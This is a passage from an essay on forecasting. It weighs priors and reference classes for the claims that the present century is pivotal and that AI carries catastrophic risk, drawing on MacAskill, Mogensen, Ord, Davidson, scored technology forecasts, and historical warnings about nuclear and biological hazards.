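The last figure is about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even raising the first, 1 in 100 million, to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 gives a factor of around 3, under reasonable assumptions, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. He says the arguments for a decisive century are informal and mostly don't rest on data or well-understood mechanisms, and that outsiders had done little to criticise them when he wrote. He doubts that they deserve much more weight than one good trial.

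### Unlikely claims and suspicious ones

Evidence can overcome a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet someone who watches the cards come out in that order should believe that they did. MacAskill accepts this, but says that the hinge claim is "fishy" as well as unlikely, like a supposedly shuffled pack that comes out in perfect order, from the two to the ace in each suit.

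Unlike a jumbled sequence, the perfect order has a plausible rival explanation. Suppose one dealer in a million forgets to shuffle a new pack, which comes sorted. Then the chance that the dealer forgets and the pack is in perfect order is 1 in a million, while the chance that the dealer shuffles properly and the pack is in perfect order is about 1 in 10^68. Anyone who sees the perfect order should conclude that the dealer didn't shuffle. A jumbled sequence gives no reason to doubt the shuffle, because forgetting to shuffle would not make that sequence more likely.

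MacAskill thinks that when people conclude they live at history's decisive moment, faulty reasoning is a likelier explanation than their being right. People who reason badly about history could easily reach that conclusion, while hardly anyone who reasons well will actually live at that moment. He also expects mistakes because present events are more vivid than past or future ones, and because people who want more action against extinction risk, himself included, may overstate the case for it. He cites failed predictions of doom as further evidence that people judge such things poorly.

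In an earlier version of the argument, the blog post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill supposes that people at the most influential time would certainly have evidence that seemed to show it, and that people in one ordinary century in a hundred would have such evidence too. The Bayes factor is then 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill thinks one in a hundred is conservative, given how momentous early Christianity, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars must have seemed to people at the time. In ancient China, the philosopher Li Si urged his ruler to unify the country because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

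Li Si's evidence was nothing like a nuclear arsenal, and someone who counts only false alarms backed by comparable evidence will find fewer of them and get a larger Bayes factor. But history is too short for this to help much. If none of the last hundred centuries had produced a comparable false alarm, the Jeffreys formula would still put the rate at 0.5%, for a Bayes factor of about 200. A factor of millions would have to come from understanding how the danger works, and MacAskill finds the arguments about that weak.

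### Mogensen's reply

*The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) is the fullest published reply. Andreas Mogensen, who worked at the same Oxford institute as MacAskill, argues that MacAskill's hypothesis is different from Parfit's. MacAskill's includes the assumption that humanity will survive and spread through the galaxy, so if we knew it was true, we would have no urgent reason to prevent extinction. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, a period in which survival is in doubt.

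The obvious repair is to require only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which someone can accept while thinking that extinction may be close. Mogensen shows that the tiny prior does not survive this repair. Let N be the number of people in the relevant population, in millions. If N were known to be n, the prior of being among the million most influential would be 1/n. Since N is unknown, we have to average over its possible values:

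prior = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

The relevant probability is the average of one divided by the population, E(1/N), which can be far larger than one divided by the average population, 1/E(N). For example, if a party is equally likely to have 2 guests or 1,000, the probability that the host likes you best is the average of 50% and 0.1%, or about 25%. It is that high because you would have a good chance at the small party. Dividing one by the expected number of guests, 501, gives only 0.2%.

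If humanity goes extinct soon, far fewer people will ever live. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation, which he puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. That possibility alone contributes 10% of 1 in 7,700, or 1 in 77,000, to the probability. This is at least thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

The mathematics is right, and it exposes an error in the original text of the 2019 post, which multiplied a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years into an expected million centuries and then used one in a million as the prior. MacAskill corrected the post in March 2020. He wrote that the prior of 1/n is conditional on civilisation lasting n centuries, and that the claim worth testing is that the present is decisive and the future is also enormous. He argued that anyone who holds either of the two views must think this combination is probable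 if we act wisely.

Someone who believes that there is a 10% risk of extinction this century, that people now can do an unusual amount to prevent it, and that survival would lead to a galactic civilisation has to give about 90% to the combination of unusual influence and a galactic future. Mogensen's correction doesn't help that person, because nearly all of his 1 in 77,000 comes from the case in which there is no future. It helps someone who claims only that AI may kill everyone. Self-sampling doesn't limit the probability of that, since being near the top in influence is not surprising in a population that is about to end.

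The prior is still low if we count only the people who have already lived, because there have been at least 100 billion of them and the prior probability of being among the million most influential is therefore at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen answers that a person deciding whether to spend or save needs to compare themselves only with future people, and that MacAskill himself thinks we are more influential than anyone before us.

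That belief comes from MacAskill's other argument, an induction from history. Educated Europeans in 1600 thought that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They would have done better to pass their money on to us than to try to improve the distant future themselves. Influence has grown with knowledge, and knowledge will keep growing, so later people will probably be more influential than we are. Mogensen points out that self-sampling makes it improbable that we are more influential than everybody who came before us, so MacAskill's two arguments are in tension.

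He also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. And if the good people can do by investing has risen as fast as the good they can do by spending, the historical trend is no reason to save. I think this is a serious problem for the advice to save, but it doesn't affect the prior.

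### Priors that favour early times

The philosopher Toby Ord replied to the 2019 post in its comments. He agreed that no available evidence could overcome MacAskill's prior, but thought the prior was wrong. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once. If the chance per century is constant, the probability that the event *first* happens in a given century is lower for later centuries. If the chance is unknown, that probability still falls over time, but more slowly.

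Ord's preferred version uses the Jeffreys prior and assumes that no such event has happened yet. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the prior probability of such an event in the next century is roughly 1 in 4,000, or 1 in 2,000 with Laplace's formula. Ord then argues for measuring history in lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century is more like a twentieth of history so far, and the prior rises to 2.5% or 5%. He thinks the available evidence can easily raise that above 10%.

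MacAskill had several objections:

- Ord's prior gives strange answers for other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to think it 50% likely that they were the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow.
- The probabilities don't add up. In a population known to be three people, they come to ¾, though one of the three must be the most influential.
- The result depends on when the count starts, which could be the origin of mammals, of humans, or of the information age.

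Ord replied that he would use this prior for events that pre-empt later ones, such as extinction, but not for strength in a population of known size. He also argued that the charge of fishiness applies to the uniform prior. Over a vast future, that prior implies that there is almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century, and it seems wrong that anyone could learn this just by assuming that the future is long.

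Two other commenters tested the priors against the past. One argued that under MacAskill's principle, a trip to the Moon within humanity's first million years would have seemed almost incredible. The other answered that under Ord's, it would have been surprising that such things took so long. A third commenter suggested averaging over many simple patterns of how influence might vary with time, and got 2% for the next ten centuries combined and more than 50% for the past, so a prior that favours early times need not favour ours.

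I think Ord's better point is about uncertainty between priors. Someone who gives his 5% a one-in-ten chance of being the right prior, and MacAskill's astronomically small number a nine-in-ten chance, gets a combined prior of about 0.5%, because MacAskill's number adds almost nothing to the average.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that being among the earliest people is much more surprising than living in the most important century. If a trillion trillion people are to come, the prior of being among the first 100 billion or so, as we seem to be, is about 1 in ten trillion. If roughly a tenth of those early people are alive now, living in the most important century is only about ten times as surprising again. Anyone who refuses to believe in such coincidences should therefore doubt that we are early, and conclude that the future is short or that we live in a simulation. Neither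 conclusion would reassure a sceptic about AI risk. Shlegeris adds that the same reasoning also weakens the case for saving, because if money really compounds for millennia, early savers are extraordinarily influential.

MacAskill can reply that early people may lack the knowledge to use their position. He also accepts that being early, living on a single planet and growing at a rate that can't last are evidence that our time is influential. He prefers to add this evidence after setting the prior, but told Ord he would understand if someone built it into the prior. In the 2019 post, it raises his probability that this is the most influential century to between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called made-up and unstable.

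This concession matters more than the dispute over labels. The specific arguments about AI don't have to start from 1 in 100 million, because everyone already knows that we are early and on one planet. From 1%, reaching 10% takes a Bayes factor of 11, and from 0.1% it takes 111. That is still a lot to ask of informal arguments, but it is a far more ordinary demand than 10 million. (The post is about centuries and the later paper about the top million people, so the figures are not strictly comparable.)

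### How MacAskill's view has moved

MacAskill has since changed his mind about much of this. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by very rapid technological change. Since writing against the hinge hypothesis, he had been informally checking whether inside-view or outside-view reasoning made better predictions. He thought certain people who reasoned from the inside view had been consistently right about the spread of the coronavirus, the date of a vaccine, solar power and progress in AI. He also argued the next five to ten years are special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

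*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years and force a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), his essay for Forethought, calls it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will permanently affect the course of civilisation, for instance if a dominant power has AI systems enforce its constitution forever. He expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly the spread between how well and how badly things could go, to fall by about a third this century. If that is right, at most two later centuries could reduce it by the same amount. He thinks most of the reduction will come from things other than extinction or an AI takeover, so his views have changed more on whether AI will transform the world than on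 whether it will cause a catastrophe.

The informal test is weak support for such a large change. MacAskill named four successes and no failures, said he wished he had kept a formal record, and acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, do not share many of his new views. His better reason is that by 2025 there were measurements of AI systems doing machine learning research, which did not exist when he wrote the original post. He did not say that the self-sampling arithmetic was mistaken, but a few years of evidence changed his mind, which is hard to reconcile with a prior that only a Bayes factor in the millions could overcome.

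## Past technology forecasts as the reference class

The economist Tyler Cowen has responded to claims about AI's long-run importance by asking "how good were past thinkers at predicting the future?" He warned against checking only the thinkers who became famous for being right. By this standard, claims about AI deserve about as much trust as past technology forecasts turned out to deserve. Holden Karnofsky addresses Cowen's question in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history.

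Technology forecasts resemble a researcher's warning about AI more closely than prophecies do. The forecasters usually had some technical knowledge and said what a device would do, often by a given date. Many were right, so the base rate is well above zero. But this record is evidence about how well people predict what a technology will be able to do and, to some extent, how it will change society. Hardly any of the forecasters predicted that a technology would kill everyone, so a 45% success rate for forecasts about lasers, satellites and office computers doesn't mean a 45% chance of catastrophe.

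### What the scorers found

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts independently rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?", short for "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred met that standard. The forecasts of satellite broadcasts to homes and business use of computers rated well, while those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives rated badly.

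About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Albright attributes this to steady trends in computing that forecasters could already see in 1967. The correct forecasts were mostly about existing machines getting cheaper and more common, which is much safer to predict than a machine that can do any intellectual work. An optimist might apply the 80% rate to AI forecasts, but that would mean narrowing the reference class only as far as is convenient.

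However, forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest in a 2012 review of old technology forecasts, which Carie Mullins, an analyst at a consultancy, carried out for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked whether the predicted event had happened, and how close it came to the predicted time, for 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a theoretical random guess.

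*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau, Mullins and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting which events would happen, while people who extrapolated numerical trends were best at predicting when. The forecasts were about as likely to be too late as too early, which doesn't fit the common belief that technologists always expect things too soon.

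Karnofsky wanted to know how accurately people predict the future when nobody has selected them for accuracy. He asked a small firm, Arb Research, to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories rather than their predictions. Arb collected about a third of their nonfiction and rated each prediction in it as right, wrong, or ambiguous. The table covers predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. Karnofsky's hit rates exclude the ambiguous predictions, and the last column gives the rates when those count as failures.

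| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate if ambiguous cases are failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens, but he also expected ground vehicles to hover. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, written for Arb, Gavin Leech (2022) concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky calls their record "fine". Karnofsky adds that the writers were mostly guessing off the cuff, whereas recent AI forecasts use surveys, long reports and explicit probabilities. He argues that even if the newer forecasts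 are no better, a claim this important deserves serious attention if it has a roughly even chance of being right.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much harsher verdict. He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored those whose predictions were precise enough to score. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. For comparison, Luu scored nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made about his own industry in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years. About half were right. Luu attributes the difference to deep knowledge of the subject, but admits that he picked the accurate forecasters from memory, which could bias the comparison.

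If Luu is right about expertise, an AI researcher's forecast about AI should be judged more like Yegge's forecasts than Kurzweil's. But Luu doesn't think this helps Karnofsky's case. Karnofsky relies on AI forecasts that depend heavily on how cheap computation will become, and Luu objects that the people who estimated this were not specialists in computer hardware. He also thinks that attaching a probability to a guess doesn't improve it.

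### Why the scores disagree

Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on who scores his predictions. His admirers credit him with 86% accuracy. Luu checked the list of predictions one of them cited for that figure and found 4 correct out of 59. Volunteers on LessWrong rated another set, the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Karnofsky reports that "false" and "weakly false" ratings outnumbered "true" and "weakly true" ones by almost three to one, so about a quarter of the decided ratings were favourable. When Luu averaged the volunteers' ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out as plainly true.

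Luu takes every prediction literally and counts near misses as failures. He also refuses to score statements that something "may well" happen, because nothing could refute them, and he found that Arb had marked some of these as right. Karnofsky is more interested in whether a forecaster saw roughly what was coming. Near misses explain only part of the gap, since counting them as failures lowers the three writers' scores by between four and nine percentage points. The rest must come from what each scorer accepts as a prediction and whose predictions they chose.

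The right scoring rule depends on how the score will be used. If someone forecasts human-level AI by 2040 and it arrives in 2043, an investor who needed the date could fairly call the forecast a failure, but a government deciding whether to prepare would have been foolish to ignore it. For the government's purpose, Luu's percentages are too harsh. Karnofsky's may be too generous, because a forecaster can raise a hit rate by predicting things that were going to happen anyway. Luu found that Kurzweil's few successes were dull ones, such as the wide use of cochlear implants in 2019, while his bold predictions failed. The three writers did better on difficult predictions. Of the 62 with a clear outcome, 25 (40%) were right, though nearly all the correct ones were Asimov's and Clarke's.

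Luke Muehlhauser, who studied old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, doubts that anyone can learn much from hit rates like these. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), he points out that most long-range forecasts are vague, give no degree of confidence, and have no simpler forecast to compare them with. He is not convinced by the random guesses that Fye and colleagues used as their standard. He also commissioned a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which set out to check at least 400 long-range predictions, but he found its results hard to learn from too.

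Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception, because they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this as their expected success rate and concludes that they were hugely overconfident. That is a good reason to discount anyone who is 90% sure of what AI will do by a given year. But many people who warn of catastrophe put the chance at 10% or so, and we can't use a record of confident forecasts to determine whether that estimate should be 5% or 15%.

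### Seventy years of predictions about AI

A narrower class contains only predictions of human-level AI, and the early ones did badly. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction, whatever year that was. A forecast at that range can still excite readers, but the date is distant enough that people are unlikely to hold the forecaster to it.

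Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were similar to non-experts', a finding that sceptics cited. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering of predictions around twenty years ahead is still a fair reason to distrust anyone who gives that estimate.

Counting each failed prediction separately has the same problem as counting every failed date for the end of the world. The predictions that had fallen due by 2010 all failed for the same reason, which is that nobody had built the predicted machine. They would still count as failures if somebody had built one in 2011, so the record shows that many people were too early but provides very little evidence of how much too early they were.

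In recent estimates, the predicted date also no longer recedes as fast as time passes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two large surveys of AI researchers. In 2022 the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2060, or 38 years away. A year later it was 2047, or 24 years away. Estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have since moved to the 2030s. The researchers could be wrong again, but they are not repeating Simon's mistake of predicting the same number of years each time.

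### Davidson's method: counting failed attempts

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) counts the years in which researchers tried and failed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and ignores what forecasters said. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and who has since heard only how much effort was going into the field and that nobody had built AGI.

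Laplace's formula treats each year as a trial. After 64 failures it gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and 20% for the period from 2020 to 2036. But the same formula would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, and ambitious research projects rarely go like that. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability, f, which he chooses by looking at other technologies. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

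1 / (1/f + n)

His central value for f is 1/300, and the calculation then runs as follows.

1. In the first year of research, the chance of success is 1/300, or 0.33%.
2. After 64 failed years it is 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364, or 0.27%.
3. Each further failure adds one to the denominator, so the chance that the next 16 years all fail is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Everything cancels except 363/379, which is 95.8%.
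4. The chance of AGI by 2036 is the remaining 4.2%.

Sixty-four years of failure lower the estimated annual chance of AGI by less than a fifth, because someone who expected the task to take centuries would not be surprised by a few decades without success. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 well below 5% can't justify this mainly by the failures so far. They need a reason to have expected, before the research began, that AGI would take many hundreds or thousands of years.

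So nearly everything depends on f, and Davidson sets it with four reference classes.

| Reference class | What it suggests for f | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that an established research field is trying to build | 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
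| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, Davidson lists 11 scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. The list includes only successes, and his cautious reading tries to correct for this. For the second class, he assumes that only two developments in history were transformative enough to count. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and prefers a range for f from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which puts the chance of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 8.9%. The reference class problem remains, but here a disagreement about classes changes the answer by a factor of six, which is modest compared with the disputes over prophecies.

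Counting calendar years treats 1960, when few people worked on AI, like 2020, when many did. Davidson's alternative counts each 1% increase in the total research effort so far as one trial. He sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same probability as it does from counting calendar years. AI has grown faster, at about 11% a year judging by its published papers, so each calendar year brings as much proportional growth as about 2.5 years at the average rate. The 64 past years then count as 159 failures and the 16 future ones as 40 chances. The probability by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. The extra failures lower the probability, but with f this low, the extra future chances raise it by more.

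Davidson also treats each 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system as one trial. One version of this gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the most expensive training run by then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Davidson rightly regarded $100 million as conservative, since OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had already cost more. His central figure for this approach is 15%. It is higher partly because he gives half the weight to a version that starts counting only when computers became powerful enough to compare with a brain, which excludes most of the failed trials. He averages over all his approaches, with an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and gets about 8% by 2036. Plausible choices of assumptions give results from 1% to 18%.

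A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the method useless because research has no clear first trial whose chance of success could tell us about later ones. Davidson accepts that research isn't a series of independent attempts. He replies that the trials are only a convenient way of spreading probability over how much time or effort AGI might need, and that models requiring researchers to complete several steps in sequence give similar answers after a few decades. The starting date looks like a more serious problem, though weighting years by technological progress reduces it. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC and every year counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 0.2%. Technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, so under Davidson's weighting the period before 1956 is worth only 139 modern years, and the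 estimate is about 3%.

The more serious limitation is that Davidson's isolated observer, by design, never learns what AI systems can do. Adding the six years from 2020 to 2026 as failures lowers the annual chance from 1/364 to 1/370, whether AI stagnated or improved enormously in that time. The method gives a defensible prior for capability, but a forecast made in 2026 that relies on it alone leaves out most of the evidence.

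### AI as a normal technology

The strongest sceptical argument from the history of technology is compatible with AI being powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Their reference class is the spread of past general-purpose technologies rather than past forecasts, so forecasters' poor record doesn't affect their case.

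Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method from the building of useful products, and both from the slow change in how organisations work. Electric power is the standard example. Factories gained little from it for about forty years after the first power stations, because owners had replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else alone. The big gains came when owners rearranged whole buildings around small motors at each machine and retrained the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous. These delays would reduce the risk of catastrophe, because people would have time to notice failures, and firms would have good commercial reasons not to hand important decisions to unreliable systems.

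The main reply came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group argues that an AI company can use its own systems to speed up its research before hospitals and factories adopt them. If that works, AI capabilities could advance quickly while the rest of the economy barely changes. The group also argues that the comparison with electricity fails in the most important respect, because motors could not help anyone redesign a factory, while a system able to do most intellectual work could. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that experiments and feedback from real use would still take time.

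The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In a joint article later in 2025, they agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until what they call strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. So past technologies are a good guide to how fast today's AI will change the economy, but not to whether a system will appear that is too different to compare with them. They are an even worse guide to catastrophe, because a dangerous enough system could do its damage from a single laboratory before anyone had adopted it.

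How fast people are adopting AI depends on the measure. An American survey found that by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, about 40% of adults under 65 had used generative AI, compared with about 20% for the internet after two years. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most of these people used it rarely, and that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. People evidently try AI much faster than they took up earlier technologies. But electricity's long delay came from reorganising work, and a survey of who has tried a chatbot doesn't measure how much work has been reorganised.

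In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues attribute this gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If they are right, the researchers agree with Narayanan and Kapoor. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, so the gap probably reflects the wording of the questions. The median date for full automation was also 48 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, so it is weak evidence for either side.

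The share of AI research that AI systems do themselves is a better test of the AI Futures Project's reply. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners revise their longer timelines if that share passes 50%, or if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. Either could happen before most offices and factories change much.

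## Expert warnings about weapons and hazards as the reference class

Many of the people who warn about AI also helped to build it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio developed methods behind today's systems, and in May 2023 they joined other leading researchers in a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their supporters group these warnings with those of physicists, biologists and atmospheric scientists about hazards in their own fields, rather than with religious prophecies, Paul Ehrlich's predictions or peak oil. Several of those scientists were right, but people remember many of these cases because of how they turned out.

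### Rutherford and Szilard

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. He later said he was crossing Southampton Row when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and a large enough mass would sustain a chain reaction. Szilard had read an H. G. Wells novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he knew such a reaction might be used in a bomb. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

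*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that warns of extinction from AI. The piece concludes that people can sometimes realise before everyone else that a drastic technology is possible, and that even a great expert's first intuition about it may be worthless. Its example of such an expert is Enrico Fermi, whose first response to the idea of a nuclear chain reaction was "Nuts!" When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that it was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Fermi later directed the construction of the first nuclear reactor.

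*Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, points out that when Rutherford dismissed atomic power, he was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons, which really was a hopeless way to produce power. It also reports the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford suspected neutrons might work and disparaged atomic energy in public to postpone a terrible weapon. If Jenkin is right, the most famous expert dismissal in this debate isn't evidence of what Rutherford believed.

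Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. The historian Alex Wellerstein went through Szilard's patent on his blog, Restricted Data, and found it mostly wrong. Its main example passes particles back and forth between carbon and beryllium, requires a two-neutron particle that nobody had observed, and could not have grown into an explosion. Wellerstein thinks a reader in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed it. Szilard needed uranium fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938. He then saw what it made possible sooner than almost anyone.

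The case shows that a leading expert's dismissal is not enough to rule a technology out. But like the story about coffee, it is a chosen example, so it can't be used to estimate how often the dismissed person is right. It is also mainly evidence about whether a technology can be built. Szilard was right that a bomb was possible, but his most urgent fear was that Germany would build one first. That fear led to the letter that Albert Einstein signed in 1939. Germany never came close, and the letter helped to start the American programme that built the bomb.

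### Two warnings from the people building the bomb

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and the group's chairman, James Franck, signed what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would begin an arms race, because other countries already knew the basic science and would have their own bombs within a few years. They proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited place instead. A panel of four physicists, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and the arms race followed, as the seven had predicted, though nobody can know whether a demonstration would have changed anything.

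The other warning is closer to the AI case because it concerned everyone on Earth. In 1942 Edward Teller calculated that a fission bomb might be hot enough to start nuclear fusion in the air, which would then spread around the planet. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and discuss it with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute".

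Teller and two colleagues set out the full argument in a 1946 report. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that hot air always loses more energy as radiation than the reactions supply, so the burning could not sustain itself. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes their one "disquieting" finding, that the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 as the assumed temperature rose. But only bombs far larger than any then being considered could have produced such temperatures.

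At the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, Fermi offered bets on whether the explosion would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* introduces the present debate with this story. Fermi's colleagues took the offer as a joke, but Restricted Data quotes the science administrator James Conant recalling that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire.

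A sceptic about AI can fairly cite this case, since specialists feared that their own invention might kill everyone and were wrong. But they knew the relevant physics well enough to settle the matter by calculation, and AI researchers have no comparable calculation. Bethe (1946) told the public that concern about a chain reaction in the air was "very well taken" and needed detailed examination, but outsiders had to take the physicists' word for the result until 1973 because the government kept the technical report classified.

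### Asilomar and nuclear winter

Biologists warned about genetic engineering before it had hurt anybody. Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 Berg and ten others asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work with containment that matched the estimated risk.

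The US National Institutes of Health issued strict rules for recombinant DNA research in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experiments found little danger. Laboratories and drug companies have since used the technique on a vast scale without causing a known epidemic. Decades of work under looser rules suggest that the hazard was small all along, even if containment prevented accidents at first. The Asilomar warning therefore also looks like a false alarm, although it caused fairly little disruption.

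Nuclear winter is harder to classify because the warning was about what would follow a nuclear war, and there hasn't been one to test it. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues used a simple climate model to estimate that smoke from burning cities would keep inland temperatures far below freezing for months. A group of biologists, including Ehrlich, wrote in a companion paper that human extinction could not be excluded. More detailed models soon gave milder results. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells might damage harvests in Asia, but most of it stayed too low in the atmosphere to do so. Since 2007 climate scientists using modern models have again found severe cooling that lasts for years, while others doubt that so much soot would rise high enough. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their weapons since the 1980s, for many reasons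 besides this warning.

### How often the experts were right

Famous stories can't provide a base rate, but several researchers have tried to count cases. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, covers 14 hazards for which a warning came well before effective action. The first reports of radiation injuries date from 1896, and the warning about CFCs, the refrigerant gases that destroy ozone, from 1974. The first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, but Britain did not ban it completely until 1999. These histories show that officials can ignore sound warnings for a century, but they can't show how many warnings are sound, because the editors began with hazards that had turned out to be real. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable.

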